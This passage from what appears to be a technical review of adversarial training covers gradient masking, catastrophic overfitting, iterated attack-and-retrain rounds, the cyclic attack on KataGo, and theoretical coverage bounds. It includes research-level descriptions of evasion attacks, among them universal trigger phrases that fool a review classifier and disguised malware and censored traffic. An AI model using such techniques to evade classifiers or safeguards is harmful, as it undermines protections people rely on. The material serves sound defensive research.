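$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\,L(\theta,\, x_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\, y)\,\bigr]$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ is the result of a one-step attack on the current model. Training can make this quantity small by making the model robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much. It can also do so by bending the loss near each image until the slope there no longer points towards the harmful changes. The attack then produces harmless images, and the training loss is low even though harmful ones exist. This is gradient masking.

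For example, suppose an attacker may change a single pixel by up to 8. The loss is 0.1 at the pixel's original value. Brightening the pixel by 1 raises the loss to 0.2, but brightening it by 8 lowers the loss to 0.05. Darkening the pixel lowers the loss slightly at first, then raises it to 3 when the pixel is 8 darker. FGSM follows the slope at the original value, so it brightens the pixel by 8 and reaches a loss of 0.05. An attacker who first darkens the pixel by 3 finds that the loss rises with further darkening, and follows that slope to a loss of 3.

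Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack. It spends half of the allowed change on a random step and the other half on an ordinary one-step attack from there. They measured how often each attack made the network wrong, with $\epsilon = 16/256$:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
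| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Two calculated steps did more harm to the ordinary network than a random step followed by a calculated one, but less harm to the adversarially trained network. That network's slope at the original image was therefore less useful to the attacker than a random direction.

The adversarially trained network showed other signs of masking. The one-step attack reached 19% of a multi-step attack's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. One-step attacks calculated on a different network fooled the adversarially trained network 36.3% of the time, compared with 26.6% for attacks calculated on the network itself. An attacker who can see inside a model should do at least as well as one who can't, so a result like this usually means that the white-box attack has failed.

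Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on the attack with the random step. The network classified more than 90% of images correctly under that attack, but 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

### Attacks borrowed from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues propose ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training attacks from other, fully trained networks. The network in training can't weaken these attacks, because its parameters don't affect them. The attacks are static, like those in one-shot retraining, and a defender could compute them in advance for the whole training set.

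To test this, the researchers calculated attacks on three networks kept out of training and recorded the error rate under the most successful attack. For one type of network, that rate fell from 40.8% with one-step adversarial training to 33.4% with the ensemble method. For a larger type, it fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, not far above the 20.2% error rate on unchanged images. Training on fixed attacks therefore gave good protection against other attacks that were not calculated on the defended network. But when the attacker could see inside the network and used the random step or many steps, the error rates were about as high as before.

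The larger network placed first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, correctly classifying an average of 95.3% of attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, and most of the leading final entries built on it. The overall winner used a different technique and also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy of any entry was 53.6%.

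### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM is so much cheaper than PGD that researchers kept trying to make it work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it could produce robust networks if it started from a random point within the limits, much like the random-step attack above but with a larger gradient step. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points:

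| Training attack | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

The networks with no robustness have the highest accuracy on unchanged images, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. Wong and colleagues found that these networks become somewhat robust early in training, then suddenly lose all of that robustness, which they named catastrophic overfitting. When training stopped just before the collapse, the network in the first row kept 38.9% robust accuracy, but its accuracy on unchanged images was only 71.1%.

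In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a run in which the collapse came around the 23rd pass through the training images. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have thought the defence had become twice as good. They also compared the direction of the gradient at each image with its direction at a random nearby point, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass. The network had become robust at first and then switched to gradient masking.

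The two teams disagree about whether the random start helps by widening the attacks' coverage. Wong and colleagues suggest that training attacks need to span the whole threat model. FGSM from the original image only changes pixels by the full $\epsilon$, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD training with every final change pushed out to the full $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so including smaller changes made no difference, and PGD training worked because PGD searched well.

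In their view, the random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a short distance. FGSM with no randomness and a smaller step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, close to the 45.6% with the random start. The random start also stops working at larger perturbations. In their experiments it worked up to $\epsilon = 9/255$, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

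Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse by adding a training penalty for nearby gradients that point in different directions. The penalty made FGSM training about three times slower. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a simpler repair, switching to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse happens. The network then recovered its robustness, although the collapse returned several times.

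Training on weak attacks can also fail outside image classification. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained spam classifiers of several sizes with the goal of reducing the success rate of a strong search-based attack to 10%. No classifier of any size reached that target when trained on a weaker attack that uses random tokens.

### Why new attacks at every step work better

Generating new attacks throughout training produces robust networks when the attack method is strong. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD, and it reached 46% accuracy under strong attacks. A network they trained on FGSM instead scored 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

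In-loop training's advantage over one-shot retraining comes partly from the number of attacks. With 50,000 images and 200 passes, in-loop training computes 10 million attacks, while one round of retraining computes 50,000. A defender could match that number by running PGD on the old model from 200 random starting points per image, but those attacks would all still target the old model.

In-loop training avoids this. With batches of 128 images, it updates the network about 78,000 times and attacks each new version. Updates are usually small by the end, so the last attacks target a network almost identical to the finished one. In the earlier notation, the training attacks come from $Q(\theta)$ for a long series of models, and the last $Q(\theta)$ is very close to the one an attacker will draw from, but only if the attacker's search resembles the one used in training.

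Even 10 million attacks are a tiny part of the attack surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at $\epsilon = 8/255$ each can take up to 17 whole-number values, so there are about $10^{3780}$ possible versions of one image. In-loop training uses 200 of them. So few can be enough because the loss has a fairly regular shape. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different changes to the image, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. One PGD run therefore seems to find a change about as harmful as any another gradient-based search would find. If the network resists that change, it probably resists the others too. Mądry and colleagues point out that these results can't rule out rare, much worse changes that gradients don't lead to.

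None of these experiments compares PGD training throughout with a single round of PGD retraining on the same network. They are therefore better evidence for using strong attacks than for updating the attacks during training. The case for updating them depends more on the reasoning above and the language-model results in the previous section.

### The cost in computation

Ordinary training for 200 passes over CIFAR-10 takes 10 million gradient calculations, one for each image in each pass. Running a ten-step attack on every image in each pass adds 100 million. One-shot retraining takes only 500,000 for its attacks, plus a second ordinary training run.

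Wong and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training with $N$ attack steps takes $N$ times as long as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues' original seven-step training would have taken about 83 hours on the hardware Wong and colleagues used. Wong and colleagues cut this to the 69 minutes in the table above by using a different network, a faster training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. For small images, the extra time in-loop training takes is therefore no longer a strong reason to settle for one round.

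### Robust overfitting

In-loop training generates new attacks on each pass but reuses the same images. After 200 passes, the network has trained on 200 attacks on each of the 50,000 images, and it can become very good at resisting attacks on those images without getting better at resisting attacks on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe robust accuracy on test images starting to decline as training continues, so it helps to stop training early.

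Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this problem is gradual and also affects training with strong attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the sudden collapse with their gradient penalty, but training for more than 30 passes still made test robustness slightly worse.

Coverage therefore has to include the images as well as the changes to them. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now use image generators to make more. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with mathematically guaranteed robustness, cites Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the training set added about 5% to guaranteed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If that continues, each further gain of that size will need twice as many images as the last.

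### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the networks on the leaderboard with the best ordinary ones:

| Images | Limit on each pixel | Best robust accuracy | Same network, unchanged images | Best ordinary network, unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
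| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, holds both records. The leaderboard has no networks from 2025 or 2026, though better ones may exist elsewhere. Both robust accuracies apply only to changes that stay within a limit on each pixel. That limit is half as large on ImageNet, so the two accuracies are not directly comparable.

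Progress before that was steady but slow. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% over six years, and that the best networks were often very large and came from industrial labs.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computation could take this. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, using ten-step PGD throughout. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With perfectly realistic generated images, one of these is

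$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. Neither affects $E$, the loss that remains however much the defender spends.

The formulas implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had used. With the same computation, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% by increasing the computation to more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and training on 300 million different generated images.

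Further progress by the same approach looks impractical. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network used. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the data, and better methods could improve on these predictions. MeanSparse has already slightly exceeded 73.7% by modifying networks after training.

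The limit near 90% may come partly from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and often misclassified them too. If they had classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.5%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed any clear sign of the original object or made the image look like something else. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three team members are a very small sample, but the result suggests that a change of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to alter what a small image shows.

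*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a scaling law for a different group of attacks, including masks, image corruptions and style changes. Ten times more training data reduced the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, while a network ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4%. Some networks trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far larger but less selective collections. None of these attacks uses gradients to search for the worst change, as PGD does, so the figures can't predict robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

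## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

In iterated retraining, the defender searches the retrained model for new attacks before a real attacker does, so the second round covers attacks that one-shot retraining would miss. In the earlier example of a detector with twelve weak points, each round left the attacker with fewer features to use, and after four rounds the attacker could no longer evade the detector.

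In that example, a weakness stayed fixed once the defender had trained on it, and the attacker's search always found a weakness if one existed. Either assumption can fail. A model can forget old attacks while it learns new ones, sometimes so regularly that the attacker and defender cycle through the same attacks and defenses. The attacker's search can also get stuck and miss weaknesses, which makes a vulnerable model look robust.

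### Forgetting earlier attacks

Malware on an infected computer has to contact the people who control it, often over an encrypted connection. A detector can't read the messages, but it can measure features such as how long the connection lasts and how many packets it carries. *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic* (Novo, 2020) trained a neural network on 86 such measurements per connection, using about 7,700 malicious connections and as many normal ones. The network missed 2.7% of the malicious connections in the test set, but 95.0% when an FGSM attack could alter all 86 measurements.

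Novo then ran five rounds of attack and retraining, and compared three rules for what goes into the training data:

- **Latest attacks only:** normal connections and the latest round's attacks, without the original malware.
- **Original data plus latest attacks:** the same, but with the original malware kept in.
- **Original data plus all attacks:** the original data and the attacks from every round so far.

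Under the first rule, the detector lost its ability to catch undisguised malicious connections, missing at least 99.8% of them from the second round on.

Under the second rule, the detector still recognised undisguised malware but stopped recognising many old disguises. It missed 0.1% of the first round's attacks after each of the first two rounds, but 85.4% after the third. None of the five retrained detectors resisted every round's attacks, and the last one missed 55.3% of the second round's attacks.

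Under the third rule, the final detector missed at most 0.1% of the attacks from any round. It also missed 4.9% of undisguised malware, slightly more than the original detector did. The training set grows with every round under this rule, and Novo warns that this may become impractical.

Novo's results also show how well each new attack worked against the detector it targeted:

| Detector under attack | Latest attacks only | Original data plus latest attacks | Original data plus all attacks |
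|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| After round 1 | 93.1% | 90.2% | 99.5% |
| After round 2 | 100.0% | 59.7% | 14.3% |
| After round 3 | 91.7% | 8.9% | 0.5% |
| After round 4 | 100.0% | 32.9% | 3.0% |

One round of retraining did almost nothing against a new attack under any of the rules. Further rounds helped a lot when the defender kept all the attacks, but did not help at all when the defender kept only the latest attacks and dropped the original malware.

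The low success rates can be misleading, because a new attack can fail against a weak detector. After three rounds under the second rule, the new attack succeeded only 8.9% of the time, but the first round's attacks succeeded 85.4% of the time against the same detector. FGSM, which takes a single step, missed weaknesses that old attacks could still exploit. When the defender kept all the attacks, no old attack did better than the new one, but Novo didn't try a stronger search. Training on FGSM may have masked the gradients, as it can in image classifiers. The attack also altered measurements that a real attacker couldn't control, so the table is better evidence about how to choose training data than about how safe a real network would be.

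### Cycling between responses

Forgetting can become a permanent cycle. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. In each round, the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every example, and the defender then trains the best classifier for those changed examples alone.

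Suppose a feature averages +0.2 in pictures of cats and −0.2 in pictures of dogs, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.5. The first classifier treats a positive value as a sign of a cat, so the attacker lowers the average to −0.3 in cat pictures and raises it to +0.3 in dog pictures. A classifier trained on these altered pictures learns the opposite rule, that a negative value indicates a cat. The attacker then goes back to the original pictures and raises the average to +0.7 for cats and lowers it to −0.7 for dogs. Retraining on these pictures restores the first rule, and the first attack works again.

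Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if the attacker can move its value at least as far as its average is from zero. They prove that the classifier never gives such a feature two positive or two negative weights in consecutive rounds. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

The game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight and relies on features that the attacker can't push across zero. A defender who responds only to the attacker's last move doesn't reach this classifier.

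Keeping old attacks would help in the example. If the feature is lowered to −0.3 in 70% of the stored cat pictures and raised to +0.7 in the other 30%, it averages zero. The same is true of the dog pictures with the signs reversed, so the feature no longer separates the two classes and using it would not help the classifier.

The theorem assumes that the defender retrains fully in each round, so it describes iterated retraining more closely than in-loop training, which takes only a small step before recomputing the attacks. It covers only this simple kind of classifier, although the spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues simulated went through a similar cycle.

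### Keeping every attack and solving for the best mixture

Suppose a defender can train three models, each on one of three attacks. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Model | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| Trained on B | 30% | 0% | 90% |
| Trained on C | 90% | 30% | 0% |

A defender who starts with the model trained on A faces attack B. Retraining on B stops it, so the attacker switches to C. After the defender retrains on C, the attacker returns to A, and retraining on A in the third round produces the first model again. Each retraining stops the latest attack completely, but the next attack succeeds 90% of the time.

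Game theory offers a way out of the cycle. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, worked on a robot that has to cross a room while an opponent hides sensors in it. If the robot always takes the same route, the opponent can watch that route, so the robot should choose among several routes at random. Their first method finds the right probabilities by keeping every response that one side has found so far. Applied to the three models, with the attacker as the side that searches, it works like this:

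1. Keep a list of all the attacks found so far.
2. Find the mixture of models that does best against the most successful attack on the list. A mixture means that the defender picks a model at random for each input, with fixed probabilities.
3. Search for the most successful attack on that mixture.
4. If the attack is new, add it to the list and go back to step 2. If it is already on the list, stop.

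Starting with only attack A on the list, the method takes three steps:

| Attacks on the list | Best mixture of models | Best attack on the list | Best attack of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trained on A: 100% | A: 0% | B: 90% |
| A, B | Trained on A: 25%; on B: 75% | A or B: 22.5% | C: 75% |
| A, B, C | One third each | Any: 40% | Any: 40% |

The third column is too optimistic until the list of attacks is complete, because a missing attack may work better. The fourth column shows what the current mixture allows. The best result any mixture could achieve lies between the two, so the defender can still gain at most the difference between them. McMahan and colleagues use the same pair of bounds to decide when to stop.

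This version requires a complete list of the defender's options. McMahan and colleagues' double oracle method avoids that by keeping a growing list for each side. At each step, it solves the game using only the listed models and attacks. It then searches for the best new model against the current mixture of attacks, and for the best new attack on the current mixture of models. When neither search finds anything better, the current mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game. If the numbers of models and attacks are finite, the method eventually stops, though the lists may become very long first.

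With neural networks, both searches are only approximate, so failing to find a better attack doesn't prove that the defender has reached an equilibrium. A random mixture also gives limited protection against an attacker who can retry. If the defender independently draws a model at random for each attempt, and each attempt has a 40% chance of success, an attacker who tries three times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

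In practice, defenders usually train a single model on all the stored attacks. If one model can learn to stop all three attacks in the example, the attacker's success rate falls to zero and the defender doesn't need a mixture. Novo's detector came close to zero when trained on the attacks from every round. Whether a model can reach zero depends on how well it can learn the attacks together and whether the stored attacks include all the ones that matter.

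### Four rounds on internet traffic and 100 on film reviews

New attacks also became less successful in two other experiments, though the attackers were still doing well when the rounds ended.

The first is *NetGuise*, the tool that disguises internet traffic to get it past a censor's classifier. The classifier uses the first 30 packets of a connection, and the tool can make packets larger or delay them. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels blocked traffic as coming from one particular allowed application. In each round, the designers trained the tool from scratch against the current classifier, then trained a new classifier on the original traffic and the tool's latest disguised traffic. The tool's success rate was 82.4% before any retraining, and 62.8%, 52.4%, 46.8% and 43.5% after rounds one to four.

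Each drop was between 53% and 59% as large as the one before. If that continued, the success rate would level off at about 39%. This rough projection, based on only four drops, suggests that even many more rounds of the same kind would not have stopped the tool. The designers think the new versions found gaps in the retrained classifier, and that closing those gaps would make it block more legitimate traffic.

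The training rule may also have helped the tool, because the classifier's training data kept only the latest round's disguises. Under a similar rule, Novo's detector forgot old attacks. The NetGuise experiment didn't include a classifier trained on all past disguises, so it can't show how much forgetting contributed.

Two rival tools did much worse under the same procedure, with success rates falling from about 60% to 15.8% and 17.8% after four rounds. The number of rounds a defender needs therefore depends partly on how varied the attacker's options are.

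These success rates are higher than a censor would face in practice, because the tool had access to all 30 packets before changing the first one. When it had to change each packet before receiving the next, its average success rate on the same data was 33.2%, even without retraining.

Giving the classifier more packets from each connection worked about as well as four rounds of retraining. With 50 packets instead of 30, the tool's success rate fell from 82.4% to 43.6%, and with 100 packets it fell to 26.1%. The classifier remained accurate on ordinary traffic. But the tool changed only the first 30 packets in this test, and a version that could change later ones might do better.

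In the second experiment, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (*Universal Adversarial Triggers*, 2026) attacked a text model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. A universal trigger is a short phrase that fools a model when placed in front of many different inputs. For example, putting "vividly thought-provoking captivating" in front of negative reviews reduced one model's accuracy on them from 89% to 9%.

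Arockiaraj and colleagues ran 100 rounds in about two hours. In each round, they searched for triggers, put them in front of training reviews and retrained the model. Accuracy on reviews with triggers rose from 3.0% to 32.9% when the training data also included the original reviews, and to 48.8% when it didn't.

Leaving out the original reviews did not reduce accuracy on ordinary reviews, which rose slightly from 82.5% to 83.9%. Leaving out the original malware, however, had ruined Novo's detector. The difference probably comes from the attacks, since a review with three extra words still contains all of the original text, whereas Novo's attack could change every measurement the detector used.

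Most of the improvement seems to have come early. In a shorter test with similar settings, 20 rounds raised accuracy under attack to 23.1%, compared with 32.9% after 100 rounds that included the original reviews. Accuracy also fluctuated from round to round, so a single round's result could be misleading.

### KataGo and the cyclic attack

The most thorough study of repeated rounds comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Yet in 2022 Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games.

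The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo with the cyclic attack. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, while other adversary stones surround the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it treats the ring as safe until the adversary captures the whole ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined whether training could remove this weakness. They expected Go to be an easy case because the rules limit the number of moves available each turn, the defender is superhuman, and people can learn to counter the cyclic attack from a short explanation. They assumed an attacker who can run KataGo's neural network on any position but can't see its parameters.

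How well KataGo defends itself depends on how far it looks ahead. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible continuations. A visit is one pass through this tree, and it usually ends with the neural network judging a new position. More visits make KataGo stronger but slower. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version needs only 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

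KataGo's developer, David Wu, had begun defending the program against the cyclic attack in December 2022. He started a small share of its practice games from positions he had written by hand to resemble the attack, and added more positions as online players found new versions of it. This is a form of dynamic adversarial data collection, in which people look for inputs that fool the current model and the developers add them to the training data. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary.

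Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the defended program. They report that its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, and that this took 8% of the computation used for the defence. They don't say how many visits KataGo had in those games. Their more detailed results, together with Wang and colleagues' earlier ones, show how new cyclic adversaries did against successive versions with 4,096 visits:

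| KataGo version | Adversarial training | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
| December 2023 | 12 months | 65% |
| May 2024 | 17 months | 75% |

Adversaries did much worse after the first five months, but later ones did better again, so more training on known positions didn't make the attack stop working. This doesn't prove that KataGo became more vulnerable after May 2023, because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time and in different ways. The last adversary still won 56% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Fine-tuning it took 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's whole training.

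Each addition to the training data did stop the attacks it contained. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries. By May, the first one's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the second's from 91% to 0%. Earlier training against the cyclic attack had left KataGo open to the second adversary, which used a different kind of attack. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board position kept KataGo from taking a stone back.

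### Nine rounds against KataGo

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of their own, starting from the undefended June 2022 version. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its general skill. It still lost some strength, winning only a third of its games against the starting version, but remained superhuman.

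With enough search, the final defender could still beat the eight adversaries from earlier rounds, losing only a few percent of its games against them. Its training data still included games from all those rounds, though Tseng and colleagues say this was not intentional.

They then tested it against three adversaries it had never met:

| Adversary | Starting point | Computation, as a share of the defender's | Win rate |
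|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | The eighth adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| First new adversary | An early version of the original, before it had learned the cyclic attack | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Second new adversary | The original cyclic adversary | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

The first new adversary is the most informative. It started training without having learned the cyclic attack and had no access to the defenders from earlier rounds, but it still found a new version of the attack that won four out of five games against a superhuman player.

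When the defender searched with eight times as many visits, the two new adversaries' win rates fell from over 80% to about 5%. The nine rounds probably contributed to this drop, because search alone had helped the undefended KataGo much less. Even with ten million visits, it lost 72% of its games to the original adversary. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against a defender with 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against defenders with up to 512. More search therefore stopped some versions of the attack but did not remove the underlying weakness.

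The new adversaries' poor results at 4,096 visits may also be due more to their limited training than to the defender's strength. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against much deeper search. Tseng and colleagues therefore don't rule out that more training would have produced a similar jump.

Some attackers also failed to find strong attacks during the nine rounds. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their KataGo targets when the targets had 16 or more visits. A defender who stopped at one of those points could have concluded that the attack no longer worked. But the ninth adversary beat every defender in the series, including those three, even when they had 4,096 visits. The three defenders had been vulnerable all along, as were the malware detectors whose attackers had too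 little training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful adversaries kept refining the first attack that worked a little instead of finding a better one.

### Many examples of one attack

All nine adversaries in the series and both of the new ones used the cyclic attack. They differed in details such as the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. One adversary built a very large inner group, while the ninth tended to build a small diamond. These differences hardly matter to a human player, because the same countermove works against all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo learned to handle the particular shapes it had trained on without learning the general idea.

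Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's convolutional network was the cause of the weakness. Such a network builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly, but a fine-tuned cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, though a much deeper transformer or another design might do better. They think learning by self-play is a more likely cause, because a program whose only opponent chooses moves the same way it does may never explore such positions.

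The number of training games is a poor measure of coverage here. KataGo played a great many games against each adversary, but each adversary repeated much the same trick, so nine rounds produced only a handful of versions of the attack. Those would have been enough if KataGo had learned the general idea from them. Since it didn't, a defender would need many more versions, and the experiment doesn't show how many.

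Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because KataGo quickly learned to resist each fixed attack. They also suggest methods such as PSRO, which extends the double oracle idea to players that learn by trial and error, and might find strategies like the cyclic attack during ordinary training. The main obstacle to collecting more attacks is the computation needed to find them. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to resist them took 282.

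## How many attack examples are enough in theory

The KataGo experiment did not establish how many attacks would have been enough. For simpler models, researchers can calculate or bound the number. The answers range from a single attack to about $10^{236}$, depending mostly on how much the model learns from each attack and how the defender chooses the attacks.

### Covers and margins

A cover is a set of training attacks such that every attack the threat model allows lies within some distance $r$ of at least one of them. Suppose the retrained model gives each input a score $s$, which is positive when the model gets the input right. Suppose also that the score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two inputs, and that every training attack scores at least $m$, which is the margin. Take any allowed attack $z$, and let $a$ be the nearest training attack. Then

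$$s(z)\;\ge\; s(a)-L\,\lVert z-a\rVert\;\ge\; m-Lr$$

The right-hand side is positive if $r < m/L$. In that case the model gets every allowed attack right, however the attacker searches.

In a spam filter, for example, distance could be the number of words that differ between two messages. If every word's weight is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, then $L = 0.5$. If the filter blocks every training attack with a margin of 2, then $m/L = 4$, and the filter also blocks any message that differs from a training attack by up to three words.

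Both $m$ and $L$ describe the model after retraining. One-shot retraining raises the scores of the attacks on the list, but it does not stop the score from falling steeply very close to them, which would make $L$ large. $L$ is also hard to calculate for an ordinary neural network, and easily calculated upper bounds are often too large to be useful. So although the condition describes a sufficient set of attacks, a defender can rarely check whether it holds.

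### How fast a cover grows

Suppose the attacker can move an input by up to $\epsilon$ in any direction in $d$ dimensions. The allowed inputs fill a ball of radius $\epsilon$, and each training attack covers a ball of radius $r$. Volume grows as the radius to the power $d$, so each small ball has $(r/\epsilon)^d$ of the large ball's volume. The number of training attacks $N$ must therefore satisfy

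$$N \;\ge\; \left(\frac{\epsilon}{r}\right)^{d}$$

If $\epsilon$ is twice $r$, a cover needs at least 1,024 attacks in 10 dimensions. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions, so covering the changes to just that one image takes at least about $10^{236}$ attacks. When the threat model limits each pixel separately, the "ball" is a cube, and the smallest number of half-width cubes that can cover it is exactly $2^d$.

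The number of possible attacks also grows quickly when changes are discrete. If a malware author can add any five of 50 harmless features, there are 2,118,760 combinations. Suppose the margin is large enough for each training attack to protect against every combination that differs from it by one swapped feature. Each attack then covers itself and 225 others, so the defender needs at least 9,376 training attacks.

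### Why fewer attacks can be enough

These counts assume that the model learns from each attack only how to handle that attack's close neighbours. Most models learn more. Ten attacks with five features each can include all 50 features. If retraining neutralises every feature in the attacks, as in the detector with twelve weak points, retraining on those ten protects against all 2,118,760 combinations.

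Searching for the worst attack can further reduce the number of attack examples needed. A linear classifier has the score $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds the weights. The most harmful change of length $\epsilon$ points opposite to $w$ and lowers the score by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. If the classifier labels the resulting point correctly, it labels every point within $\epsilon$ of $x$ correctly, even in 784 dimensions. But the worst point depends on $w$, so the defender has to recompute it whenever retraining changes the weights.

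### Random noise as a substitute for attacks

A defender who can't search for attacks might instead add randomly noised copies of the training examples, hoping to cover the attacks a search would have found. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) worked out how much margin this guarantees for any linear classifier that classifies every original and added example correctly. Margin here is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest original training example, which corresponds to $m/L$ above.

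With fewer than $d+1$ added examples, that margin can be zero. If the defender already knows the best boundary, $d+1$ well-placed examples are enough to force every such classifier to use it. If the defender creates examples only by making limited changes to existing ones, some datasets need at least one added example for each original.

Random changes are much less efficient. In 784 dimensions, a random step of length $r$ typically moves an input only about $r/28$ towards a given boundary, because $\sqrt{784}=28$. Most of the step goes sideways. Rajput and colleagues prove that with $n'$ randomly changed examples at distance $r$, the guaranteed margin is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

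$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n' + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

With a million random examples, 784 dimensions and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is $0.22r$. Raising it to $0.5r$ would take more than $10^{40}$ examples.

Larger noise helps: if the noise size $r$ is several times the best possible margin, roughly $d^2$ random copies of each training example guarantee a fixed fraction of that margin. For $d = 784$, that is about 615,000 copies, ignoring a constant factor. With much larger noise, the two classes mix so much that no linear classifier can separate them.

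Rajput and colleagues also found that a broader group of classifiers, which can have curved boundaries, may need about $d+1$ added examples for every original. None of their theorems covers attacks that the defender recomputes during training, which they leave as an open problem.

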